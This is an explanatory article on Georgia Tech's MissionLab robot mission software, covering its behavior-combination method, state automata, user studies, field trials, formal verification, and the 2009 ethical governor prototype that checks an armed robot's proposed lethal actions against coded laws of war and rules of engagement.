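# MissionLab, Georgia Tech's robot mission software, and the ethical governor prototype built in it

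## What MissionLab is and how it turns a plan into a robot program

MissionLab is a set of software tools for specifying, simulating and running missions for one or more mobile robots. An operator draws the mission as a diagram, and the tools translate it into a program that drives either simulated or real robots. The Mobile Robot Laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech) in Atlanta developed MissionLab from the mid-1990s, largely for military missions and with money mostly from DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. The roboticist Ronald Arkin directed the laboratory from 1987 to 2022, according to the IEEE Computer Society's profile *Ronald Arkin*. In 2009 his group used MissionLab to build a prototype "ethical governor", a component that checks an armed robot's proposed lethal actions before they reach the weapons and suppresses or changes any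 that its coded rules do not permit.

MacKenzie and Arkin (1997), in *Evaluating the Usability of Robot Programming Toolsets*, described a field in which experts wrote each robot mission by hand in general programming languages such as C++ and LISP. People who could not program were limited to canned missions. The experts shared no common language for describing a mission, and a program for one robot commonly needed significant rework before it would run on another, even a similar one. Before MissionLab, members of Arkin's Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Laboratory configured each team of robots manually and hard-coded each task, which the laboratory's *User Manual for MissionLab version 7.0* (2006) describes as complex and error-prone. They designed MissionLab so that operators could assemble missions from ready-made pieces, and so that the description of a mission would not be tied to a particular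 robot until the last moment.

### Behaviors and how they add up

The smallest pieces are behaviors. A behavior is a small program that turns what a robot senses into a proposed action, such as moving toward a goal or away from an obstacle. Several run at once, and each produces a vector, an arrow whose direction is the proposed heading and whose length is the strength of the proposal. MacKenzie, Arkin and Cameron, in *Multiagent Mission Specification and Execution* (1997), give the rule for combining them. Multiply each vector v by a weight w, then add:

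V = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ

The system normalizes the sum and sends it to the motors, and the cycle starts again with fresh sensor readings.

A worked case makes this concrete. Let the goal lie due east, and let the goal behavior propose an arrow of length 1 in that direction, (1, 0). A post 0.25 meters in radius stands due north of the robot, its center 1.25 meters away. MissionLab's obstacle behavior first adds a safety margin to the post's radius; with a margin of 0.5 meters, this gives a circle of 0.75 meters. Inside the circle the push away from the post is set to infinity. Outside it the push fades from 1 to 0 over a further distance, here 1 meter. The robot is half a meter outside the circle, so the push is 0.5 toward the south, (0, −0.5). The manual lists default weights of 0.8 for goals and 1.5 for obstacles for one of the laboratory's hand-coded robots. With those weights:

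0.8 × (1, 0) + 1.5 × (0, −0.5) = (0.8, −0.75)

The robot heads about 43 degrees south of east. If it were half a meter farther from the post, the push would be zero and the robot would drive straight toward the goal.

The attraction of this method is that the robot can make the detour without a map or a planned route. But if the post is due east, between the robot and the goal, the two arrows point in opposite directions. At a push of about 0.53 they cancel, leaving the robot with no heading. MissionLab's library includes two behaviors that can break such a tie: Noise, which adds random motion, and Probe, which steers toward open space. The weights set trade-offs, so outside the safety margin a large enough goal weight will overcome the push from the obstacle. Only the push inside the margin, which is infinite, works like a prohibition.

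Weighted addition is one of several ways to combine behaviors' outputs. In the subsumption architecture, the best-known rival at the time, a high-priority behavior's output, when it has one, overwrites those of the behaviors below it. MissionLab's language can describe both schemes, but the laboratory mostly built for its own design, the Autonomous Robot Architecture (AuRA), which adds vectors. AuRA includes both deliberate planning and quick reaction. According to MacKenzie and colleagues, in missions made with MissionLab the human takes the place of the planner by choosing and arranging the behaviors.

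### Assemblages, states and triggers

An assemblage is a coordinated group of behaviors that a designer can reuse as a single behavior. Wander, for example, combines Noise, Probe and obstacle avoidance, with weights of 1.0, 0.8 and 1.0 in one version. Once Wander is in the library, other designers can add it to a mission without examining its parts. Assemblages can contain other assemblages, and a designer can even direct three robots as one assemblage, much as a company commander gives orders to a platoon rather than to each soldier.

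Adding vectors determines how a robot moves at one moment. To sequence the stages of a mission, MissionLab uses a finite state automaton, a diagram of operating states joined by transitions. One assemblage or behavior is active in each state. A perceptual trigger, a sensed condition such as "can detected", moves the robot to the next state. Formally, the automaton consists of a set of states, a function that gives the next state for each state and trigger, a start state, and a set of accepting states that mark the end of the task.

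MacKenzie and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that collects empty soda cans and has five states.

| State | What the robot does | What moves it on | What happens if it loses the can |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Powers up | Goes at once to Look for can | – |
| Look for can | Wanders | Detecting a can leads to Pick up can | – |
| Pick up can | Tries to grasp the can | Holding the can leads to Look for basket | Returns to Look for can |
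| Look for basket | Wanders, carrying the can | Detecting a basket leads to Put can | Returns to Pick up can |
| Put can | Places the can in the basket | Returns to Look for can | – |

The robot uses the same Wander assemblage to look for a can or a basket, so it moves the same way in both searches, and only the trigger that ends the search differs. There are no accepting states because the robots that inspired the example, at a 1994 competition of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), ran until somebody switched them off.

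The last column shows how the robot recovers from a mistake. A robot that drops its can on the way to the basket goes back one state and tries to pick the can up again. If that fails, it goes back one more state and searches. The designer has to draw an arrow for each of these recoveries, and small details can go wrong. In the manual's code for this mission, the robot checks for a basket before it checks for a lost can. If both triggers fire in the same cycle, it proceeds to Put can without a can, then goes to look for another one. This hardly matters with soda cans, but the general difficulty has persisted. *Behavior Trees for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes a company team that still specified its robot missions with state machines, and found that the state machines left fallback behavior out of the model and limited how quickly the robots could react.

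### From a drawing to a running program

The operator draws the automaton in CfgEdit, MissionLab's configuration editor, using circles for states and arrows for transitions. Clicking a circle brings up a list of available behaviors, and clicking an arrow brings up a list of triggers. Further menus set the parameters, such as the coordinates of a goal or the distance at which the robot should react to an obstacle. In the manual's first exercise, the operator makes a robot shuttle between two points, using two "GoTo" states, one for each point, and an "AtGoal" trigger in each direction.

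People who cannot program can do some of this work, but not all of it. MacKenzie and colleagues distinguish three jobs. Writing a new basic behavior requires knowing a language such as C++ and the robot's architecture. Users can combine behaviors into assemblages graphically, but they still need to understand behavior-based control, for example to choose weights. Only the third job, picking finished skills from the library and ordering them into a mission, is meant for the ordinary operator. The laboratory later timed users doing that kind of work.

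CfgEdit saves the drawing as text in the Configuration Description Language (CDL). A CDL file lists the behaviors and triggers a mission uses, their parameters, and how they fit together. For example, one line of the soda-can mission sends the robot from "Look for basket" to "Pick up can" if the "drop can" trigger fires. The file does not describe how each behavior works internally. The designer also does not need to specify a robot at first and can leave placeholders, called "binding points", where the sensors and motors will go.

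Binding fills the placeholders. The operator presses a button and chooses a control architecture and then a type of robot, and the software matches the sensors and motors the mission requires with those the robot has. It tries to use as few robots as possible and prompts the operator when there is a choice. For the can collectors, MacKenzie and colleagues bound three copies of one mission to three robots named Io, Ganymede and Callisto. The robots did not coordinate their work beyond avoiding each other, which they did with a behavior that treated green objects as fellow robots.

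A mission can move to a new machine only if that machine's library has the behaviors the mission needs. In 1997 MissionLab could generate code for two architectures, AuRA and the one used on DARPA's Unmanned Ground Vehicles. The second offered three behaviors: move to a goal, follow a road, and accept remote control. A mission that used only these behaviors could run on either architecture, but the soda-can mission needed others and could not run on the DARPA vehicles.

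For a mission bound to AuRA, three translations follow, and one press of the Compile button in CfgEdit starts them all:

1. A code generator combines the CDL file with the library's definitions of states and triggers and writes a program in the Configuration Network Language (CNL). CNL is C++ with additions for passing data between parts that run side by side. Each behavior becomes one such part, and the laboratory's missions typically had around 50.
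2. The CNL compiler turns this into ordinary C++, and adds the code that carries data from one part to another, so that the author of a behavior need not write it.
3. A standard C++ compiler produces the finished program and links it with the libraries of behaviors and hardware drivers. The manual's term for the result is a "robot executable".

### One program, simulated or real

The operator starts the mission from mlab, MissionLab's console, which shows a map with the robots, their trails and the obstacles they have detected. The operator chooses a simulated or real robot in a dialog box. The robot executable is the same in both cases, because it only takes in sensor readings and gives out movement commands. On a real robot, the readings come from its sensors through HServer, a program that drives the hardware. In simulation, mlab supplies the readings and moves the robot's image in response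 to the commands. The simulated world consists of a floor plan and circular obstacles, which the operator can place one by one or scatter at random by choosing their sizes and the share of the ground they cover.

MacKenzie and colleagues ran the same executable first in the simulator and then in the laboratory itself, on an MRV-2, a wheeled robot made by Denning. The mission sent the robot past two waypoints to a spot where a person steered it by remote control, and then back to the start. They show the map from each run but give no measure of how closely the two agreed.

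*Real-time Cooperative Behavior for Tactical Mobile Robot Teams*, a 1997 proposal to DARPA from Georgia Tech and Honeywell, argued that running identical control code in simulation can give "a high degree of confidence" that a real mission will go as expected. That is a fair claim about the mission's logic. If an arrow in the automaton points to the wrong state, the simulated robot will go to the wrong state too, and somebody can correct the drawing before any hardware moves. The claim is weaker for sensing and handling objects, because mlab provides both in simulation. For example, three of the simulated soda-can robots gathered every can into the circle marked as the basket. The real robots at the 1994 competition, running a similar program, could only set the cans down near the wastebasket because their hardware could not put them in.

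### Versions and funders

Work on MissionLab began under a DARPA task titled "Flexible Reactive Control for Multi-Agent Robotic Systems in Hostile Environments". Its aim was to control robots, singly or in groups, in surroundings that change quickly and may contain an enemy. The core tools (mlab, CfgEdit and the translators for CDL and CNL) date from this period. According to Georgia Tech and Honeywell, the first customer was DARPA's Unmanned Ground Vehicle program, which was developing robotic scout vehicles for the Army.

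The next program, also from DARPA, was Tactical Mobile Robotics, for which the two institutions requested about $1.2 million over three years. Version 4.0 of MissionLab added urban warfare behaviors and HServer, which let MissionLab control a wider range of robots and sensors. Honeywell contributed a tool that checks in advance whether a robot's computer can run a mission fast enough. For copyright reasons, the public release replaces this tool with a dummy.

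Up to this point, a person had chosen every state, trigger and weight. DARPA's Mobile Autonomous Robot Software (MARS) program funded ways to hand some of those choices to the software. One addition, a planning "wizard," builds a new mission from stored missions that had worked before. Another adjusts the weights of behaviors while the robot is running. A third uses Q-learning, a method of learning from rewards, to select whole assemblages. The designer supplies the available behaviors and triggers and specifies which outcomes earn a reward, and the software learns when to use each behavior.

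The successor program, MARS-2020, focused on getting different systems to work together. It enabled MissionLab robots to join missions with robots running software from the University of Pennsylvania and the University of Southern California. The laboratory also added behaviors for keeping or regaining radio contact, and better methods for estimating a robot's position. A project for NAVAIR, the US Navy's air systems command, then combined the planning wizard with an auction in which robots bid for tasks. That project was still under way when the laboratory issued the version 7.0 manual in July 2006. MissionLab and its source code were free to download, but the software was not widely used, according to *Robotic frameworks, architectures and middleware comparison* (2017).

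The Army Research Office, rather than any of these programs, funded the ethical governor, under a separate project that the laboratory describes on its page *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment (ARO)*. The project was about how to make an armed robot comply with the Geneva Conventions and its rules of engagement, and the researchers already had MissionLab at hand.

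## Tests of MissionLab with users and in military missions

By the time the Army Research Office paid for the ethical governor, Georgia Tech had been testing MissionLab for about ten years. The laboratory had timed people as they built missions and run missions on robots in corridors, outdoors and in a firefighting training building. It later worked on calculating a mission's chance of success before the robot sets out.

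### Timing people at the editor

MacKenzie and Arkin recruited 12 people for their experiment. Three already knew MissionLab, four could program but had never used it, and five could not program. The researchers had hoped to get three to six students from the Army's Reserve Officers' Training Corps to help judge the software's value to the military, but they got only one.

Each participant built a practice mission with help and then worked alone in CfgEdit on five tasks:

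- Send a robot to a flag and back.
- Collect mines one at a time and take them to a disposal area.
- Retrieve a flag while avoiding surveillance, moving only when the commander signals that it is safe.
- Probe the unknown objects in a minefield and mark each as a mine or a rock.
- Stand sentry, which meant chasing and "terminating" enemy robots and then returning to guard the base.

Participants had 20 minutes for each task and two hours in all. A solution counted only if it worked in two different simulated worlds. On average, a mission took two compilations and 7.4 minutes, about half the 15-minute target that the designers had set themselves. Choosing a behavior for a state took an average of 6.2 seconds, but some people needed 20 or 30 seconds. MacKenzie and Arkin concluded that the list of behaviors confused newcomers.

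Four of the participants also did the tasks in C, several days before or after their CfgEdit session. They received C functions that matched MissionLab's behaviors and triggers, so they had to write only the logic that connected them. They averaged 12.4 minutes and four compilations per task in C, compared with 5.9 minutes and two compilations in CfgEdit. CfgEdit was faster in 12 cases, and the times were similar in four. The article's summary of results gives one case in which C was faster, but the discussion just before it gives two, one each for participants 2 and 11. Both had used CfgEdit first, so they had already solved the tasks once before they started in C.

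Two people took the sessions in each order, too few to separate practice effects from differences between individuals. One of the four had also used MissionLab before. The halved time is believable because CfgEdit removes most of the typing and many chances for error, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

The simulated robots were also much more capable than real ones. A single sensor reading gave the identity, color and position of every object in range, and the robots could move in any direction without turning. The experiment therefore measured how easily people could specify a mission, not whether a robot could find a mine. In the sentry task, enemy robots were the red ones, and the instructions included no check on whether an attack was permitted.

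Georgia Tech's 2001 final report on its Tactical Mobile Robotics project describes a larger study with less encouraging results. The 29 participants were mostly undergraduates, and about two had military experience. In the first session, they planned routes by clicking waypoints on an aerial image or map. They had to bring a robot unseen to a hospital entrance at night in one task, and send two robots to watch buildings at an airport that insurgents had seized in the other. On average, they met 82% of the critical requirements in the hospital task and 79% in the airport task.

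About a week later, the participants had to build whole missions from states and triggers. The averages fell to 55% for the one-robot mission and 40% for the two-robot mission, and nobody met every critical requirement in either.

The project team argued that MissionLab suits people with little computer experience, because novices did as well as experts. In the harder single-robot mission, novices scored 69%, experts 50% and the intermediate group 30%. The groups were so small that these erratic scores are weak evidence for any conclusion. Novices and experts can also score alike because a task is too hard for both.

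### Reusing and repairing missions

The laboratory developed MissionLab's planning wizard to make missions easier to specify. The wizard uses case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the stored solution to a similar one. Moshkina, Endo and Arkin (2006) describe the steps in *Usability Evaluation of an Automated Mission Repair Mechanism*. The operator marks the mission on a map in mlab and enters requirements, such as the type of task and whether it takes place indoors. The wizard searches its stored missions for a match and adapts it, for example by changing the number of robots or the target coordinates.

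Each candidate gets a rating of up to five stars. The rating drops if the mission fits the requirements poorly or if an earlier user reported that it failed. The operator then opens a candidate in CfgEdit and can change it by hand. In an earlier study by the same laboratory, the wizard shortened planning and made complex missions more accurate.

Moshkina and colleagues tested an addition to the wizard that helps users repair a failed mission. The user plays back a recording of the run and stops it at the point of failure. The software looks up which state the robot was in at that moment and prompts the user with a few set questions. It then moves a waypoint, inserts a missing state or replaces a wrong one.

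Thirty people took part, 15 with the repair feature and 15 without. Fewer than half were students, and only three of those were studying computing. Each person had up to 45 minutes to create and, where necessary, correct each of three simulated missions.

| Mission | What the user had to correct | Successful without repair feature | Successful with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waypoint navigation | A route that enemy robots had blocked | 86% | 92% |
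| Biohazard survey | A missing action | 60% | 86% |
| Hostage monitoring | A wrong action | 71% | 93% |
| All three | | 72% | 90% |

Missions in the repair group also met 97% of their requirements on average, against 82% in the other group, a statistically significant difference. The feature did not save a significant amount of time or increase satisfaction, though users who had it found MissionLab easier to learn.

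The percentages for single missions come from only 13 to 15 people each. The researchers also excluded one member of the repair group, who had ignored instructions and had too little computer experience, which may have made the feature look slightly more effective than it was. A more serious limit is that each test mission called for one of the three repairs the software could make. The result is good evidence that the feature helps with those faults. A few participants made other mistakes, which the feature could not repair efficiently.

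The wizard's library depends on users' judgments of whether a mission succeeded. Kira, Arkin and Collins, in *A Design Process for Robot Capabilities and Missions Applied to Microautonomous Platforms*, proposed filling it with scores from simulation instead. Their example was a search for chemical hazards by teams of very small robots. Design tools generated 16,000 possible teams that differed in size, speed, sensor range and other features. They planned to simulate these teams and store the scores so that a designer could look up which teams had done well. Simulation makes the ratings more consistent, but any error in the simulator also affects the stored scores.

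### From simulated cities to real corridors

For the Tactical Mobile Robotics program, the laboratory had to show that MissionLab could handle military missions in cities. Arkin, Collins and Endo, in *Tactical Mobile Robot Mission Specification and Execution*, began with four simulations:

- **Approach to a building.** Two teams of robots crossed downtown Atlanta toward the state capitol. They stayed close to walls, and each team covered the other's advance.
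- **Room clearing.** One robot inspected a room while another covered the entrance.
- **Stealth approach.** A robot came out of the woods, used parked cars as cover, and crossed a street when it was clear of enemy forces.
- **Airfield inspection.** Several robots inspected sites such as the control tower. A larger robot carried a tiny one close to a hangar and released it to look inside.

Arkin and his coauthors report that all four simulations succeeded, but they do not give the number of attempts. The simulations show that an operator can express elaborate teamwork in MissionLab's states and triggers. The simulator supplied the sensor readings, so the simulations did not test whether a robot could spot an enemy soldier across a street.

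The team then tried a simpler mission on a Pioneer AT, a four-wheeled robot with sonar and a color camera. It had to leave one room, follow a corridor and check a room two doors away for an enemy, which the researchers represented with a red object. They had a floor plan and knew the object's color in advance. The robot drove 1.25 meters out of the first room, followed the corridor for about 7 meters, then used sonar to search for a doorway on its right. It was supposed to enter the room unless its camera detected red.

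The researchers describe two runs. With no red object present, the robot entered the room. With the object there, it stopped at the door.

These runs showed that the mission, the sonar and the camera could work together on a real robot. However, mlab's display showed the robot entering the room about a meter before it reached the door. The team attributed this error to an inexact map and to the robot estimating its position from the turning of its wheels, which lets small errors build up. The robot still found the door because the mission relied on sonar rather than coordinates at that point.

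Recognizing an enemy was far easier in the test than it would be in a real mission. The robot relied on color detection, a placeholder for better vision systems that other contractors were developing, so another red object, such as a fire extinguisher, might also have stopped it.

In 2000 the team took its missions to Fort Sam Houston, an Army post in San Antonio, Texas. The eventual plan was for a robot to approach a hospital, climb its stairs and inspect a room inside. Georgia Tech's final report covers each part separately.

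Outdoors, a Pioneer robot covered about 140 meters in five and a quarter minutes, guided by satellite positioning with corrections from a rooftop base station. The team estimated that the robot's position readings were accurate to within 10 centimeters more than 95% of the time. Near one tree, the robot sometimes lost the satellite signal and tracked its position from its wheels, then corrected its course when the signal returned 5 to 10 seconds later. Medium-to-high grass interfered with the sonar and made the robot weave.

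The team did not attempt the stairs. The tracked robot meant to climb them had arrived just a few weeks earlier, and it only drove back and forth under MissionLab's control.

In an indoor test, a Pioneer robot had to find a colored object in another room about 50 feet (15 meters) away. It succeeded in six of the eight runs analyzed. In one failure, it missed the second doorway and gave up because the designers had not drawn a transition for that case. In the other, it failed to detect the object, probably because of the lighting. A designer can correct the first failure by redrawing the automaton, but not the second, which was a sensing problem.

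Eight runs give only a rough estimate of the success rate. By a standard calculation, they are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 35% to 97%. The team had also discarded runs spoiled by interference or a wrong configuration.

The next trials, at the Montgomery County Public Safety Training Academy, used the tracked robot with a laser scanner added. In a dimly lit building, it followed a hallway, looked for a biohazard sign on the wall, entered a room and searched for a labeled bucket. It succeeded in eight of ten consecutive runs, and the team attributed the failures to minor errors in measuring distance. An outdoor mission succeeded in all three runs. Neither mission needed commands from the operator after it started.

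Together, the trials are good evidence that missions drawn in CfgEdit can run on real robots outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that they do so reliably, because there were few runs and the team first adjusted each mission to the site.

### Calculating the chance of success

The Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction, paid for a three-year project to add formal verification to MissionLab. Formal verification uses mathematics to check whether a program meets stated requirements. The project was meant for missions such as finding a biological weapon, where a robot may not get a second attempt. *Designing Autonomous Robot Missions with Performance Guarantees* (Lyons, Arkin and colleagues, 2012) describes the project's main tool, a mathematical language called PARS (Process Algebra for Robot Schemas).

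Checking the program alone would not be enough, because the same program can succeed on a dry floor and fail on a slippery one. Arkin, Lyons and colleagues, in *Getting it Right the First Time*, set out four things to model:

- **The program.** MissionLab translates the mission's CNL code into PARS.
- **The robot.** Its model gives the movement that follows from each command, with a random error for effects such as wheel slip.
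- **The sensors.** One laser scanner, for example, has a modeled range of 8 meters and an error of 15 millimeters.
- **The environment.** This model includes the layout of the building, the objects in it and properties such as the friction of the floor.

The operator chooses the last three from libraries and states what the mission must achieve, such as finding the target within a time limit. Some requirements must always hold, such as avoiding any obstacle the robot senses. The software can verify these by examining one cycle, because the program repeats the same cycle. To verify that the robot will eventually reach a goal, the software has to track the robot from cycle to cycle. A robot at position p that moves at speed v for time t will next be at p + vt.

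Random errors turn the next position into a spread of possible positions. Suppose a robot travels back and forth between points A and B, and each leg adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 meters along the line of travel. After one leg, the robot has a 99.7% chance of being within 0.3 meters of where it should be. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of legs, so after nine legs it is 0.3 meters, and the robot has only a 68% chance of being that close.

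Real missions involve many more variables, and checking every combination could take far too long. In *Performance Verification for Behavior-based Robot Missions* (2015), Lyons, Arkin and colleagues instead treat the problem as filtering in a Bayesian network, which means updating a set of probabilities from one step to the next.

The "performance guarantee" that comes out is usually a probability, not a promise. It also assumes that everything apart from the mission program works. Arkin and Lyons's team give the chance of overall success as:

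Mission effectiveness = Pr(U ≤ u_max | S) × Pr(S)

Here U is the time the mission takes, u_max is the longest time allowed, and S means that the hardware, robot software, radio link and operator all perform as required. The verification software calculates the first factor. If that is 0.95 but the chance of S is only 0.8, the mission has a 76% chance of success. The six successes in eight runs at Fort Sam Houston are closer to an estimate of the first factor, because the team excluded runs spoiled by interference or configuration errors.

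*Characterizing Performance Guarantees for Multiagent, Real-Time Systems*, by Lyons, Jiang and colleagues, compares two robots that are about equally likely to end up near their goal. When they fail, one usually stops just short and the other ends up far away. The operator needs to know this difference, but a single probability can hide it, so the researchers want the software to show the whole distribution of outcomes as well.

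The project's first demonstration was a biohazard search in the basement of the laboratory's building. A Pioneer robot drove up a ramp, through double doors and along a hallway to a red container. The demonstration illustrated such a mission but did not test a prediction. O'Brien, Arkin and colleagues later compared the software's predictions for a biohazard-search mission with experiments, and reported in *Automatic verification of autonomous robot missions* that the predictions were accurate.

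In *Formal Performance Guarantees for Behavior-based Localization Missions*, Lyons, Arkin and colleagues (2016) made the comparison for several missions, with and without localization. In localization, the robot uses its sensors to correct its estimate of where it is. The predictions were again accurate, and the benefit of localization depended on the mission. A designer can therefore find out before a mission whether adding localization is worthwhile.

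Agreement in a handful of missions is a reason to trust predictions for similar robots in similar buildings, but it does not make the method exact. Verification methods "can at best approximate real robot performance", according to *Establishing A Priori Performance Guarantees for Robot Missions*, a later paper from the same line of work, because the underlying problem is undecidable, meaning that no general procedure can settle it for every program. The models are a more ordinary source of error. If the floor is more slippery than the one in the library, the calculated probability will be too high, even if the mathematics is correct.

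## How the ethical governor was built in MissionLab

A mission that is likely to succeed can still be unlawful, so the Army Research Office's project aimed to add the permission check that the laboratory's sentry task had lacked. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) lists three components that the laboratory built as prototypes in MissionLab: the ethical governor, a responsibility advisor that briefs the operator before the mission, and an "ethical adaptor" that restricts the robot's weapons if an attack does more damage than expected.

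### A checkpoint in front of the weapons

The governor sits between the behavioral controller, which proposes the robot's next action, and the actuators, which carry it out. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, describe it as a separate module that intercepts the controller's signals and examines those that involve lethal force. The governor exchanges little information with the robot's planning software, so a designer could add it to a robot without a planner.

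The position matters because the governor acts after the controller has added up the behaviors' proposals, so no choice of weights can outvote it.

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, trace the ethical governor's name to James Watt's governor for the steam engine. Two weights spin with the engine, and as it speeds up, they swing outward and reduce the flow of steam, which keeps the speed within safe bounds. In the robot, the controller takes the place of the engine, and the bounds are ethical. The comparison is loose because Watt's governor continuously measures and corrects what the engine is already doing, while the ethical governor checks an action before it happens, more like a safety lock.

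In the formal description, the governor lets a proposed action, ρ, through if it belongs to the set of ethical lethal responses. Otherwise, the governor replaces ρ with the null response, ø, which means no lethal action, or with an acceptable alternative. It must then notify the planner, so that the robot can replan, and warn the operator which constraint ρ would have broken.

### The rules as records

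Each constraint is a record in a database. Here is the one that protects cultural property:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition | Marks the rule as a prohibition or an obligation |
| Origin | Laws of war | Gives people the source of the rule |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition | Gives people a short name for it |
| Full description | No attacks on cultural property, including buildings for religion, art or science | Explains the rule to people |
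| Activity | Active | Switches the rule on or off for a mission |
| Logical form | TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark | Gives the program a condition to test |

"Discriminated" here means that the robot has identified the target as legitimate. The origin and the two descriptions don't affect the decision, but they let the governor give a reason in plain language when it blocks an attack. The general format also includes a classification, such as "discrimination" or "proportionality", which sets the order in which the program applies the rules.

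The logical form is stricter than the text in one respect. The text forbids attacks on a protected building, whereas the logical form forbids attacks on any identified target near one, even with a weapon too small to damage the building. Somebody must also decide what distance counts as near, because the record doesn't specify it, and an operator could read and accept the whole record without learning that distance.

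The prototype keeps these records in two stores. Long-term memory contains the laws of war, which rarely change and apply to every mission, and short-term memory contains the rules of engagement for the current mission. Prohibitions can come from either source. One rule of engagement, for example, forbids attacks outside the mission's boundaries. Obligations, such as "Enemy convoys must be engaged", come only from the rules of engagement. Under the design, changing long-term memory would require permission from two people.

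### From a proposed shot to a decision

Suppose an armed drone identifies a group of enemy soldiers next to a museum, and the controller proposes to fire. The proposal passes through up to six parts of the governor:

1. The **evidence generator** collects the proposed action, the sensor readings, information about the target, the mission's boundaries and any outside intelligence. It turns them into statements that are true or false, such as "the target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
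2. The **evidence blackboard** holds these statements where the rest of the governor can read them.
3. The **constraint marshaller** fetches all active constraints from both stores.
4. The **constraint interpreter**, a logic program written in a form of Lisp, matches the statements with the conditions in the constraints and works out which conditions are true. In this case the cultural-property prohibition is true, so the interpreter sends a message to suppress the attack.
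5. The **collateral damage estimator** looks for a proportionate way to attack. It runs only if the interpreter finds no objection, so the proposal to fire near the museum never reaches it.
6. The **lethality permitter** is the gate to the actuators. When it receives the suppression message, it changes the outgoing action into one without lethal force, and the drone resumes its mission.

The planner also receives the reason for the suppression and can pass it to the human commander. The governor recomputes the evidence each time the controller proposes an action, so permission from one cycle does not carry over to the next. If the soldiers walk away from the museum, the same proposal may produce a different result a moment later.

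### When the robot may fire

Before the interpreter tests any constraint, four conditions must hold. The robot must be authorized to use lethal force, there must be a military need, a person must have accepted responsibility, and the robot must have identified the target with enough certainty. For the last condition, the design gives each possible target a class, such as "combatant", and a certainty λ. The robot may treat the target as belonging to that class only if λ reaches a threshold τ, which people set before the mission. If λ is below τ, the robot could maneuver for a better view rather than fire.

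This check also covers a case that the cultural-property rule misses. If the robot has not identified the target, "TargetDiscriminated" is false, which makes the rule's whole condition false, even if the target is standing in a museum doorway. The prohibition then does not apply, and the robot holds its fire only because the algorithm checks the identification separately.

Let F₁ to Fₘ be the active prohibitions and O₁ to Oₙ the active obligations. The governor goes on to consider proportionality only if:

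(not F₁) and (not F₂) and … and (not Fₘ) and (O₁ or O₂ or … or Oₙ)

Every prohibition must be false, and at least one obligation must be true.

| Is any prohibition true? | Is any obligation true? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Hold fire: an attack would break no rule, but no rule requires it |
| No | Yes | Look for a proportionate attack |
| Yes | No | Hold fire |
| Yes | Yes | Hold fire: the prohibition prevails |

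The first row is unusual because an attack that breaks no rule still needs an obligation. In *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and Duncan accept that a system could conceivably fire on permission alone. They require an obligation because it ties each attack to an explicit order that a person has read and accepted, which makes it easier to establish who is responsible.

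The rule also makes forgetting to enter an obligation safer than forgetting a prohibition. If an obligation is missing, the robot holds its fire when it should have attacked, but the governor cannot detect a missing prohibition and may allow an unlawful attack.

When a prohibition blocks an attack on a previously identified enemy who has surrendered or been wounded, the governor reclassifies that person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly forces to take them prisoner. When a prohibition blocks any other attack, the robot reports the problem, replans and continues its mission.

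### Choosing a weapon and a release position

An attack that passes the interpreter may still do too much harm to civilians. The laboratory based its check for this on political philosopher Michael Walzer's Principle of Double Intention. The older Principle of Double Effect excuses civilian deaths that an attacker foresees but does not intend, if they are proportionate. Walzer's version adds a duty to reduce those deaths as far as possible.

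The collateral damage estimator searches for an acceptable attack in this order:

1. Choose the most effective weapon, given the target, the military necessity and the setting.
2. Go through every release position from which that weapon would neutralize the target.
3. Discard any position that would break a prohibition, for example because the blast would reach a hospital.
4. Estimate the "carnage" from each remaining position. This combines damage to buildings with casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly forces.
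5. Keep the position with the least carnage.
6. If that is acceptable for the target's military necessity, return the weapon and the position. If it is not, or if no lawful position exists, repeat the search with a less effective weapon.
7. If no weapons remain, report failure, and the governor suppresses the attack.

The third step matters because the interpreter's first check examines the target's surroundings, while the search checks where the weapon's effects would fall. A convoy may be far enough from a hospital for an attack to be lawful in principle, but a weapon released from some positions would still damage the hospital.

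Military necessity is a number from 1 to 5 for how important it is to engage the target. It sets the most collateral damage the governor will tolerate:

| Military necessity | Most collateral damage tolerated |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The researchers made up these values for the demonstration. Levels 3 and 4 have the same limit, so the five levels produce only four different results. "High" is the top category, so at level 5 the table sets no limit, and only the prohibitions can stop an attack.

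The estimator tries the most effective weapons first and stops at the first one that has an acceptable position, so it minimizes collateral damage for that weapon and not across all weapons. Arkin and colleagues, like Dennis and Fisher, describe it as maximizing the chance of neutralizing the target while minimizing collateral damage. No search can always do both, because the most destructive weapon is often also the most effective.

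Suppose a drone carries a bomb and a missile, and the bomb ranks as more effective. From its best lawful position, the bomb would cause medium collateral damage, while the missile could destroy the same target and cause none. At military necessity 2, medium damage is unacceptable, so the search rejects the bomb and selects the missile. At military necessity 3, medium damage is acceptable, so the search returns the bomb without checking the missile, and the higher necessity leads to avoidable harm.

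The software would come closer to Walzer's principle if it compared all the weapons above some minimum effectiveness and chose the least harmful. One reason to start with the most effective weapon, as the laboratory's search does, is that a weaker one may fail to stop the target, and a second strike could endanger more people.

The main algorithm also changed slightly. The 2009 version went directly from the proportionality search to "Engage Target", although the search could already fail and suppress the attack. The later version from Arkin and colleagues adds an explicit instruction not to engage if the robot cannot achieve proportionality.

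After an attack, the ethical adaptor compares the damage estimate with the damage that the robot or people on the ground observe. If civilians die or the damage is greater than expected, the adaptor raises a number called "guilt", which cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes. As guilt rises, the adaptor disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. Once guilt reaches a set maximum, the robot can no longer fire and may only do work such as reconnaissance. The adaptor supplies the feedback suggested by the comparison with Watt's governor, but only after an attack that may have harmed someone.

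### What the laboratory designed and what it coded

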